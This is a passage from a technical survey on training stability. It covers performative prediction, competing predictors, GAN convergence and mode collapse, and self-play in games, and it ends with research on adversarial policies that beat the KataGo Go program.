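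Mixing in data that the predictions do not affect also helps. Lee and Zrnic show in *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) that if the predictions never affect a fraction α of the data, retraining tolerates a sensitivity 1/(1 − α) times as large. But a predictor that can't tell affected cases from unaffected ones converges to a compromise between them. In the example, suppose 60 percent of the cases are unaffected and the event occurs in 20 percent of those. Retraining settles at a forecast of 40 percent, but the event occurs in 70 percent of the affected cases.

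Small steps and extra data help less when the outcome changes abruptly with the prediction. In an example from the 2020 paper, a model announces a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the number is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the model alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No stable model exists, because every announcement causes an outcome that a different number would have predicted better.

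### The hospital's forecast

Hudson's hospital example has the same structure. Extra care cuts the risk of death from 90 to 20 percent, but only patients with a forecast risk above 70 percent receive it. If the developer retrains on the latest group of patients, the forecast is always wrong by 70 percentage points.

With small steps, the forecast hovers around 70 percent instead. Each group that gets the care moves the forecast down about two and a half times as far as a group without the care moves it up, because the actual risk is about 50 points from the forecast with the care and 20 points without it. The two effects balance when the hospital gives the care to two groups in seven. The table compares the results.

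| Forecasting method | Forecast | Patients who get the care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit to the latest group | 20% and 90% in turn | 50% | 55% |
| Small gradient steps | close to 70% | 29% | 70% |
| Best expected score | exactly 70% | none | 90% |
| Accurate conditional predictions | 90% without care, 20% with it | all | 20% |

Steadier training therefore leads to more deaths here than alternating forecasts do.

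Conditional predictions remove the oscillation because each report then has a fixed target. A report can still change which of the two risks the hospital observes.

Suppose the hospital keeps its threshold and applies it to the predicted risk of death without care, which starts at 60 percent. The hospital withholds the care, 90 percent of the patients die, and training raises the prediction. Once the prediction passes 70 percent, the hospital gives the care and stops observing patients without it, so the prediction stays just above 70 percent. The prediction no longer goes back and forth, and the patients get the care, but it is still almost 20 points too low.

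### Several learners

With several learners, each one's training data also depend on the others' predictions. Piliouras and Yu study learners that all predict the same outcome from a set of features, such as funds forecasting a price. Each learner's model is a set of weights that add up to one. The outcome moves against the predictions by an amount proportional to each learner's influence. The learners all minimise squared error by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales the weights to add up to one again.

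In this model the stable point is also the optimal one. Piliouras and Yu prove that training reaches it if the learning rates are small enough for the given influences. They also prove that, for two features and any fixed learning rate, training becomes chaotic once the learners' total influence is large enough. Chaotic here means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again. Adding learners can therefore make training unstable even if each one uses a small learning rate.

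Their numerical case has two independent features with variances 3 and 7. If every learner starts with the same weight p on the first feature, the weight after one update is

p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))),

where η is the learning rate and L the total influence. The stable weight is 0.7. Near it, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so small errors shrink only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.476. With a learning rate of 0.05 and learners that each have an influence of 1, eight learners converge and nine do not. At L = 14, a start at 0.2 gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and the weight never settles. Reducing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.03 would restore convergence near the stable weight.

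The zero-sum score would not prevent this, because these learners take the outcomes as given when they calculate their gradients. Conditional predictions would prevent it if the predictions affected the outcome only through a specified action.

Total influence is a crude measure because it also matters who influences whom. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, record this in a matrix. Each entry is an upper bound on how far one learner's best retrained model can move when another learner's deployed model changes by one unit. The bound equals the sensitivity of the first learner's gradient to that change, divided by the curvature of the first learner's loss. The matrix's spectral radius is the long-run factor by which repeated multiplication by the matrix scales errors each round. If it is below one, repeated retraining converges at a geometric rate to a single stable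 combination of models from any start.

Suppose two navigation companies retrain on traffic that both have influenced. A change in the first company's model shifts the second company's best reply by 1.6 times as much, and a change in the second company's model shifts the first company's best reply by half as much. An error that passes from one company to the other and back shrinks to 0.8 times its size, so retraining converges. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. An older condition uses the square root of the sum of the squared influences, which is about 1.68 here. Because this is above 1, the older condition does not guarantee convergence.

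The guarantee does not hold above the threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems in which every learner that sees only its own information accumulates loss in proportion to time, however it retrains. This result covers a limited number of rounds, and that number grows as the spectral radius approaches one. Other systems above the threshold are harmless, such as the counteracted forecast that converged with small steps.

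### Finding a stable model can be hard

When ordinary retraining fails, there is probably no efficient algorithm that finds the stable model in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete as soon as εβ/γ is slightly above one. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which researchers do not expect an efficient algorithm. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

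An algorithm that learns about the problem only by deploying and refitting models can need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This is a separate result, and it does not depend on any unproven assumption about computation.

Hard cases arise only when many parameters influence one another through the data. For a single forecast of one event, a stable value is easy to find if the actual chance changes continuously with the forecast. The developer can test the middle of the range, keep the half in which the actual chance crosses the forecast, and repeat. Twenty tests locate an accurate forecast to within a millionth. Conditional predictions also avoid the hard cases, because the true probabilities do not depend on the reports. Finding those probabilities is an ordinary learning problem once every action gets tested.

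A developer could add a penalty that increases the curvature γ until the condition holds, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful stable points. Such a penalty can also make a dishonest forecast optimal. For example, if a developer adds (p − 0.5)² to the Brier penalty, the best report for an event with a 90 percent chance is 70 percent, even when the report influences nothing.

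### What a no-regret learner reaches

Farina and Perdomo avoid both the convergence condition and the hardness result by asking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single one. Their theorem uses the idea of regret. Suppose a learner deploys models θ₁ to θ_T and observes the data points z₁ to z_T. With ℓ(z; θ) as the loss of model θ on data point z, its regret is

Regret_T = Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

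Regret_T is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, both measured on the data that actually occurred. A no-regret algorithm makes Regret_T / T approach zero for every possible sequence of data, including one in which each data point depends on the model just deployed.

By the theorem, if a developer stores all T models and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture is stable to within Regret_T / T. This means that on the data the mixture causes, no fixed model's expected loss is lower than the mixture's by more than that amount. The result holds however the predictions influence the data, even if the data change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold.

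The short proof uses the gap in each round between the deployed model's loss and the loss of any fixed alternative model on the same data.

1. The mixture's expected disadvantage against the alternative is the average, over all rounds, of the expected gap on the data that each deployed model causes.
2. The data point in each round is a fresh draw from exactly that distribution. The observed gap therefore equals the expected gap plus an error that averages zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Such a sequence of errors is called a martingale difference sequence, and its sum also has an average of zero.
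3. The average observed gap is at most Regret_T / T, by the definition of regret.

The guarantee in the last step holds for every sequence of data, so the argument holds however the model affects the data.

Retraining on the latest outcome alone is not a no-regret method. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, it has a squared error of 1 in every round, while always announcing one half would have had an error of 0.25. Retraining on all past outcomes is a no-regret method. Starting from 0, it announces 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7, and approaches one half.

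The same method gives the hospital a running average of past outcomes, which approaches 70 percent. Gradient descent under the Brier penalty gives the same average if the step size in round t is 1/(2t). The general bound implies that after 10,000 patients the mixture is stable to within about 0.001. About 70 percent of the patients die, so no constant forecast would have fitted these data better than 70 percent. But a mixture can be stable even if none of its members is accurate. Nearly every forecast in this one is wrong about the patients to whom the hospital applies it, because a forecast slightly below the threshold leads to a 90 percent death rate and one slightly above it leads to 20 percent.

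Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter notion of regret, which compares the predictor in each round with an expert who knows the actual chance given the forecast just made. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a predictor has no regret in this sense exactly when its average error goes to zero. The hospital's predictor does have regret in this sense, about 0.10 per patient. A predictor without such regret can still make forecasts that never converge. In the bank run, it could switch between 10 and 90 percent forever and be accurate each time. If the forecasts converge, the limit is accurate.

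Farina and Perdomo's proof also covers any number of learners. If each learner runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, the mixture of their joint histories is stable, meaning that no learner could lower its expected loss on the resulting data by switching to a fixed model. This holds however strongly the learners influence the data, even in settings where Piliouras and Yu find chaos, provided the algorithms still have no regret. The guarantee requires drawing one moment at random from the training history and using every learner's model from that moment, because models drawn from different moments can form combinations that never occurred in training.

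### Applying the results to competing predictors

When two predictors report on every action, the zero-sum score doesn't change their regret in Farina and Perdomo's sense. On data that have already occurred, the rival's loss is a fixed number. It appears in both the predictor's own total and the best alternative's total, so it cancels. Predictors with no regret on ordinary loss therefore have none on the zero-sum score. The theorem guarantees the same stability in both cases, and competition adds no protection against steering.

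Farina and Perdomo pose as an open question which kinds of influence make stable models optimal as well. The zero-sum score changes the loss so that the honest point is both stable and optimal under any kind of influence, unless the rival has permanent errors.

The convergence conditions are of little use for these predictors. Under a hard rule, the loss does not depend on the report for an untaken action, so the curvature is zero and the conditions cannot hold. Under a softmax with a temperature of 0.05, if one action has a report of 0 and the other a report of 1, the decision maker takes the first about twice in a billion decisions. The curvature is so small that the entries in Mahrous and Di Pietro's matrix are around a billion. Yet with enough data, retraining would succeed at once, because the best fit to the new outcomes is the true probability for every action, whatever the predictors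 reported before. The predictors' reports influence only how often each action appears in the data, and the conditions do not distinguish this from influence on the outcomes themselves.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem does apply, because it requires neither curvature nor a smooth response. It also implies more for conditional predictions than it did for the hospital's single forecast. The true probabilities are the same in every round, so they are one of the fixed alternatives that the theorem compares the mixture with. A predictor's expected Brier penalty exceeds that of the true probabilities by its squared error on the action taken. A no-regret predictor's average squared error on the actions taken must therefore go to zero. If two actions each have their own adjustable report, the general bound for gradient descent limits this average to 0.0042 after a million decisions, which corresponds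 to a typical error of 6.5 percentage points. Real training should do much better, because the bound allows for the worst possible data.

The average leaves out every report about an untaken action. At the stuck point described earlier, where both predictors underrate action 1 and a hard rule keeps taking action 2, no other model has a lower expected loss on the data the predictors cause. This state is therefore stable, although it is not an equilibrium. The definition of stability holds the data fixed, so it leaves out what a predictor could gain by changing the action.

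A stable mixture also guarantees little about the last model, which is usually the one that developers deploy. For example, a predictor could report the truth in every round except those numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in which it makes a large error. It would err only 21 times in the first 1,048,576 rounds, so its average regret would be tiny and the mixture would be almost perfectly stable. But if training stopped at that last round, which is a power of two, the deployed model would be one of the bad ones. Gradient descent is unlikely to behave like this, but the theorem does not exclude it. Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem does cover the last model, but it requires conditions that these predictors don't meet.

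Real training also differs from what the no-regret theorem assumes. The guarantee for gradient descent requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, so that training cannot get stuck at a local minimum worse than the best one. The Brier penalty is convex in the reports, but not in the weights of a neural network that produces them. The theorem would still cover a network if its training were known to have no regret, but the standard bounds do not establish that. These bounds also assume that the developer deploys a new model after every update. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether the result holds when developers make many updates between deployments, as they usually do.

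## What generative adversarial networks show

The standard regret bounds do not cover neural networks, but researchers have long practical experience of training two networks against each other. Since 2014 they have used a design called the generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce realistic images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The other, the discriminator, learns to give high scores to generated images and low scores to real ones, while the generator learns to make images that get lower scores.

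In the classic version, one network's gain is the other's loss. If both networks could represent any function, the game would have a single equilibrium, in which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator cannot tell them apart. As with competing predictors, developers want this equilibrium, but it is uncertain whether training reaches it.

### A GAN with two parameters

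Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied a GAN with one parameter per network. In this Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0. The generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the score ψx. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + exp(−t)).

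The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator learns to give positive numbers higher scores, so ψ rises, which pushes θ down towards 0. When θ reaches 0, ψ is at its largest, so θ overshoots and becomes negative. The discriminator's slope then has to reverse, and the same thing happens from the other side.

With very small steps, θ changes at the rate −f′(ψθ) · ψ and ψ at the rate f′(ψθ) · θ. This keeps θ² + ψ² constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever at the same distance. Near the equilibrium f′ is 1/2, and the matrix that relates the two rates to θ and ψ has the rows (0, −1/2) and (1/2, 0). Its eigenvalues are ±0.5i. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which a small deviation grows or, if negative, shrinks, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation. The real part here is zero, so the pair only rotates. With larger simultaneous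 steps, it spirals outward, as in the xy game.

Nothing pulls the discriminator's slope back to zero. Even if the generator already produces the right number, a discriminator with a nonzero slope pushes it away again. A gradient penalty pulls the slope toward zero by subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's payoff, which changes the eigenvalues to −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4). The penalty does not move the equilibrium, because the slope is already zero there.

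| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | circles forever |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | spirals in, to 28% of the distance per circuit |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | moves in without rotating |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | moves in without rotating, but slowly |

For full-sized networks, the penalty applies to how steeply the discriminator's score changes as the image changes. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalising this slope on either the real or the generated images makes training converge, if the steps are small and training starts close enough to the equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation. Some other popular remedies fail even on the Dirac-GAN. For example, the Wasserstein GAN does not generally converge there if the discriminator gets a fixed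 number of updates for each generator update.

Researchers still use the Dirac-GAN to test new methods. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the generator close to a running average of its past parameters. This penalty also gives every eigenvalue a negative real part.

### Mode collapse

GANs can also fail through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of image in the real data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a standard test in which each image combines three handwritten digits. The 1,000 possible combinations are equally common, and a separate classifier reads the generated digits, so missing combinations are easy to count. DCGAN, a design from 2015, produced only 99 of the 1,000 combinations. The later and stronger StyleGAN2 produced 940.

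The generator's gradient comes from the discriminator's slope at the images it currently produces. If the generator never produces the combination 731, it gets no gradient that would improve its version of 731, even though the discriminator keeps receiving real examples. Huang and colleagues add that a generator can satisfy the classic loss by moving all its images just across the boundary between generated and real images.

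*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) describes a form of collapse in which the generator covers every kind of image but produces little variety within each. Counting the combinations would not reveal this lack of variety.

### Resting points that are not equilibria

Around 2019, researchers began to check whether GANs that had trained successfully were at an equilibrium. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) examined networks at the stage of training where they performed best. Most were close to stable stationary points, and all showed some rotation. At an equilibrium, the generator's loss would also be at a minimum with the discriminator held fixed. The generators produced good images, but their loss was at a saddle point, where some small changes would raise it and others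 would lower it.

It may seem odd that gradient training can rest at a point where one player could improve. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, give a general condition for this, and a small game that meets it shows how it happens. One player chooses x to minimise

0.5x² + xy + 0.25y²,

and the other chooses y to maximise it. Both gradients are zero at x = y = 0. With x at 0, the maximising player gets 0.25y², so y = 0 is the worst possible choice and any other number would be better. But suppose y rises to 0.1. The minimising player's gradient then moves x below zero, and once x is below −0.05, the gradient on y turns negative and brings y back down. The eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.66i, so the pair spirals into a point that is not an equilibrium. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast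 enough to stop the ball rolling off.

Mazumdar and colleagues also show that three earlier methods for improving convergence can settle at such points. Their own method cancels the rotation near stationary points, so the only stable ones left are local equilibria, where neither player can gain by making a small change alone. On a small GAN whose data formed eight clusters, ordinary gradient training soon collapsed to fewer clusters, while their method recovered the true distribution. The method needs second-derivative information, and the analysis does not rule out endless cycles farther from stationary points.

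In a more direct test, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020, *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*) trained three kinds of GAN on two image collections for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. If training had reached an equilibrium, the generator's loss could not have fallen further. In all six experiments it fell rapidly, and the images lost their quality completely. The generator had produced good images only because the discriminator kept responding to its changes.

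GAN training can fail because there is no equilibrium to reach. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this for cases where the generator cannot match the data. Suppose the data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, while the generator can only produce bell curves with a standard deviation of up to 1. Its best match is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Real samples then lie farther from 0 on average, so the best discriminator treats distance from 0 as a sign that a sample is real. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator does better by shifting its curve to one side. With a shift of 1, the average distance of its samples from 0 rises from 0.80 to 1.17. The discriminator would then have to change too, and in a Wasserstein GAN no pair of choices is stable for both players. An equilibrium does exist if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

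### Newer methods

GANs have since become much easier to train. Huang and colleagues combine gradient penalties with a relative loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). This loss compares each generated image with a real one, using f(D(generated) − D(real)), where D is the discriminator's score. The comparison keeps a boundary close to every real image, so a generator cannot succeed by moving all its images across a single boundary. Earlier work showed that the relative loss has no local minima where the generator leaves out some kinds of image.

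That result describes the shape of the loss, but gradient training may still not find a path that lowers it. In the Dirac-GAN, the real number 0 always scores 0, so the relative loss is just f(ψθ) and the pair circles as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relative loss alone does not always converge. They also prove that adding a penalty on either the real or the generated images makes training converge when it starts near the equilibrium, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues. The table gives their results for a small network on the three-digit test.

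| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalties on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | diverged | 693 of 1,000 combinations |
| Relative | diverged | all 1,000 combinations |

With a single penalty, training diverged under both losses. The theorems guarantee convergence with one penalty only when training starts near the equilibrium, and a randomly initialised network starts far from it. With both penalties, training was stable, and the choice of loss then determined whether the generator covered everything. In a larger network, the new method also outperformed StyleGAN2 on pictures of faces, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75 against 3.78. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones.

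Hyun, Lee and Heo (*Scalable GANs with Transformers*, 2025) built on this loss and reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection. Simply enlarging the networks often made training diverge. A wider network's output changes more with each update, so they made the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. Developers also use adversarial training to finish models trained in other ways. Lin, Yang and colleagues (*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, 2026) improved an existing image model's FID from 8.26 to 3.63 this way.

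Some of the old problems have returned at larger scale. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained fast text-to-image generators against a discriminator that reads image features through a random mixture, which developers normally draw once and keep throughout training. Image quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly declined. By then the discriminator separated real from generated images by a wide margin of about 5.0, but this fell to about zero when the researchers substituted a new mixture. They concluded that both networks had adapted to the original mixture, and that errors which showed up only weakly through it stayed poorly corrected. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

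### Comparing GANs with competing predictors

A generator learns about real data only through the discriminator, and the discriminator learns only how real data differ from the generator's current output. Each network's target therefore changes as the other network changes. A competing predictor has a fixed target, because it is scored against the real outcome, and the true probabilities stay the same whatever its rival reports. It would still learn from outcomes without a rival, whereas a generator without a discriminator would have nothing to learn from.

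This difference appears in the two games' matrices. In the Dirac-GAN without a penalty, all the non-zero entries at the equilibrium describe one player's effect on the other, which produces pure rotation. The predictor game has no such entries at the honest equilibrium, and the curvature of its scoring rule already acts as a penalty, so rotation is less of a risk for predictors. It could still occur between networks that cannot represent the truth exactly, because their errors never vanish and each network's reports keep affecting the other's gradient.

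An experiment with GANs supports the idea that a fixed target makes training more stable. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, point out that the adversarial loss does not specify which image a generator should make from which random input, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good answers. They added a term that favours images close to the random input, which singles out one answer. Without this term, training diverged at every setting they tried, with FIDs (lower is better) between 172 and 178 after 20 epochs. With a well-chosen amount, the FID was about 54. But the term also pulls the generator away from realistic images, so they had to reduce it during training. After 100 epochs, the FID was 29.4 if the term stayed constant and 8.5 if it was reduced. A predictor's target is the truth, so developers have no reason to reduce its influence during training.

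The two networks in a GAN also have different jobs, so a developer cannot replace one with a copy of the other. Competing predictors have the same job, so a developer can train one against an exact copy of itself, which removes the interaction.

Competing predictors can still get stuck at stationary points that are not equilibria, but for a different reason than GANs. A GAN stays at such a point because whenever one network moves, the other reacts. Two predictors that underrate an untaken action get stuck because small changes to their reports on that action don't affect their scores. Farnia and Ozdaglar's test would therefore not detect the problem. If a developer froze one predictor at the stuck point and kept training the other, nothing would change, and the pair would look like an equilibrium. The developer would have to test reports far from the current ones. The method of Mazumdar and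 colleagues would not help either, because its guarantee excludes stationary points with an eigenvalue whose real part is zero, and under a hard decision rule every untaken action produces such an eigenvalue.

Failing to reach an equilibrium also has worse consequences with competing predictors than with a GAN. Developers can accept a GAN that is not at an equilibrium if its images look good, but at the point where the predictors get stuck, the decision maker keeps taking the worse action.

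Mode collapse closely resembles predictors' neglect of rarely taken actions. A generator gets gradients only for the images it produces, and a predictor only for the actions that the decision maker takes. However, the GAN's training data contain every kind of image, including those that the generator leaves out. A better loss could therefore restore all 1,000 digit combinations, and a new random mixture could expose errors that the old one had hidden, without any new data. An untaken action has no outcome to train on. The zero-sum score compares two scores, as the relative loss does, but both are for predictions of the same outcome, so it cannot be computed for an untaken action.

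Neither game's scores reliably show whether training has succeeded. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a discriminator's loss may reveal little about how good the images look. GAN developers can at least look at the images or count the digits. Two competing predictors have an average zero-sum score of zero at both the honest equilibrium and the stuck point. Their accuracy on the actions taken is also perfect at both, so a developer who sees only these results cannot tell which one training has reached.

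## What self-play in games shows

As with competing predictors, the scores of programs that learn games by self-play do not measure how well training is going. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. A copy wins as often as it loses, so the average score in a zero-sum game is zero however well the program plays. Researchers therefore measure exploitability, the average amount the best possible opponent would win against the program, playing each side half the time. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

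### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss −1. It plays rock 60 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 percent each. Against a copy of itself, paper earns 0.4 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.4, so training makes paper more common. Once paper is common, scissors earns the most, and later rock does again.

In rock-paper-scissors, if each move's probability grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its average payoff, the product of the three probabilities never changes, and the strategy circles forever. Paper peaks at 60 percent, then scissors does, then rock again, and no move falls below 12.6 percent. Each move averages exactly one third over a full circuit. Rock's growth rate is the probability of scissors minus that of paper. Rock's probability ends the circuit where it began, so paper and scissors must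 have been equally common on average, and the same argument works for the other moves.

The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which has an exploitability of zero. The current strategy never gets close to it. At every point of the circuit, the best opponent would win between 0.20 and 0.42 points per game.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that this behaviour is general. They study a family of no-regret methods that choose the strategy that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on a few moves. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The players' regret still shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, and their average strategies still approach equilibrium.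 We therefore cannot tell from a regret bound whether training settles down or keeps cycling.

The proof uses a measure of distance from the equilibrium that stays constant when the equilibrium uses every move. When the players use moves that appear in no equilibrium, this distance shrinks until those moves disappear. So if the game's only equilibrium is pure, meaning each player always makes the same move, the current strategies converge to it from any starting point.

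Storing and averaging old networks is awkward, so researchers have looked for methods whose latest strategy converges in other games too. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives such a method for players who see only their own payoffs and their opponents' moves. The latest strategy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, as fast as the average strategy's error can.

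### Pulling the strategy towards a reference

A common remedy is to penalise a strategy for moving away from a reference strategy. The methods that circle also have a penalty, but it stays the same size while past payoffs accumulate, so its relative effect shrinks. Applying the penalty again in every round prevents this.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, do this with a method called magnetic mirror descent. Each update maximises the expected payoff minus two penalties. One is α times the strategy's distance from the reference, called the magnet, and the other limits how far the strategy moves in a single update. In rock-paper-scissors, with equal probabilities as the reference, small steps and α = 0.1, the strategy ends each circuit near the equilibrium at about 34 percent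 of its starting distance from it. Their theorem also covers finite steps. In this example it allows a step size of up to 0.1, and at 0.1 the strategy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least about 1 percent per step.

But a fixed reference also changes where training ends up. If the reference gives every move equal probability, training ends at a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses moves by a softmax of their payoffs with temperature α. This matches the true equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, but not in general. When the two differ, exploitability stays above zero however long training runs, as *NashDreamer* (2026) points out.

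DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, avoids this by repeatedly updating the reference. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop of three steps. The first adds the penalty to the game's rewards and credits each player's penalty to the opponent, so that the game stays zero-sum. The second trains the players until their strategies settle. The third makes the settled strategies the new reference.

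Matching pennies illustrates the loop. In equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. Both references start at 99.9 percent heads. With a penalty strength of 0.2, the first round settles at 89.6 percent heads for one player and 26.3 percent for the other. Solving for the later rounds gives 47 and 39 percent, then 48 and 50, then 50 and 50 to the nearest percent. The sequence approaches the equilibrium, although each round stops short of it.

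In Stratego, both players hide the identity of their pieces, so good play includes bluffing. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players and reached third place on the largest online platform for the game. It also won over 97 percent of its games against earlier programs, though it had not trained against any of them. But after training it still gave bad moves a small probability, because a softmax gives every move a probability above zero. Perolat and colleagues had to remove these moves with additional training and filters.

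The proof for DeepNash's loop covers exact strategies in small games, and nobody can compute the full program's exploitability in a game as large as Stratego. Magnetic mirror descent with a moving magnet converged in experiments by Sokota and colleagues, but *NashDreamer* reports that no convergence theorem is known for it.

### How close trained networks get

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compares three ordinary policy-gradient methods, one of them based on magnetic mirror descent, with four specialised methods, including DeepNash's. In 7,000 training runs on five fairly large games with hidden information, the three ordinary methods did about as well as each other, and none of the specialised methods beat them. The comparison used new software that computes exact exploitability in these games. Researchers had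 built specialised methods on game-theoretic algorithms because they had assumed for years that ordinary policy-gradient methods would fail in games with hidden information.

The ordinary methods needed unusual settings. They use an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many moves and acts much like a pull towards equal probabilities. They did best on average with a bonus weight of 0.05 to 0.2, whereas popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers may therefore have blamed the methods for a badly chosen setting. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games resemble one another, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that all the methods were probably still improving when training stopped.

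Their exact solvers store a separate strategy for every situation instead of using a network. The solvers' results also show how much performance depends on whether a game needs randomised play. The table gives exploitability after 512 rounds in four of the games, where 1 means that the best opponent always wins. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of all past strategies. Discounted regret minimisation is a modern method.

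| Game | Fictitious play | Discounted regret minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.0010 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.29 | 0.0004 |

In Dark Hex, the first player has a fixed strategy that always wins. In the other three games, the average result of best play is a fraction of a win, which only randomised play can produce. The old method solves Dark Hex almost perfectly and does badly in the others. Four games are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern from the theorem about pure equilibria.

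Networks remain much farther from equilibrium than the modern solver does. After ten million steps, the estimated exploitability of magnetic mirror descent was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. These estimates come from trained opponents, so the best possible opponents might win more.

Newer methods have not clearly changed this. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of past strategies as the moving reference. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, its exploitability at default settings was 0.076, against 0.30 for DeepNash's method and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent, but the methods tied when each was tuned separately. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that policy gradients with this kind of pull toward a reference strategy reach an approximate equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game. The time required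 grows as a polynomial in the number of game states, so the result is of little help for games with billions of states.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of it and trained an attacker to beat that copy. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

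The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by letting it build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo does not detect. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

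KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a later network. But after further training, the attacker used a variation of the same attack to win 47 percent of games against that network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

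Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own defence, with more training and more example positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

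| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

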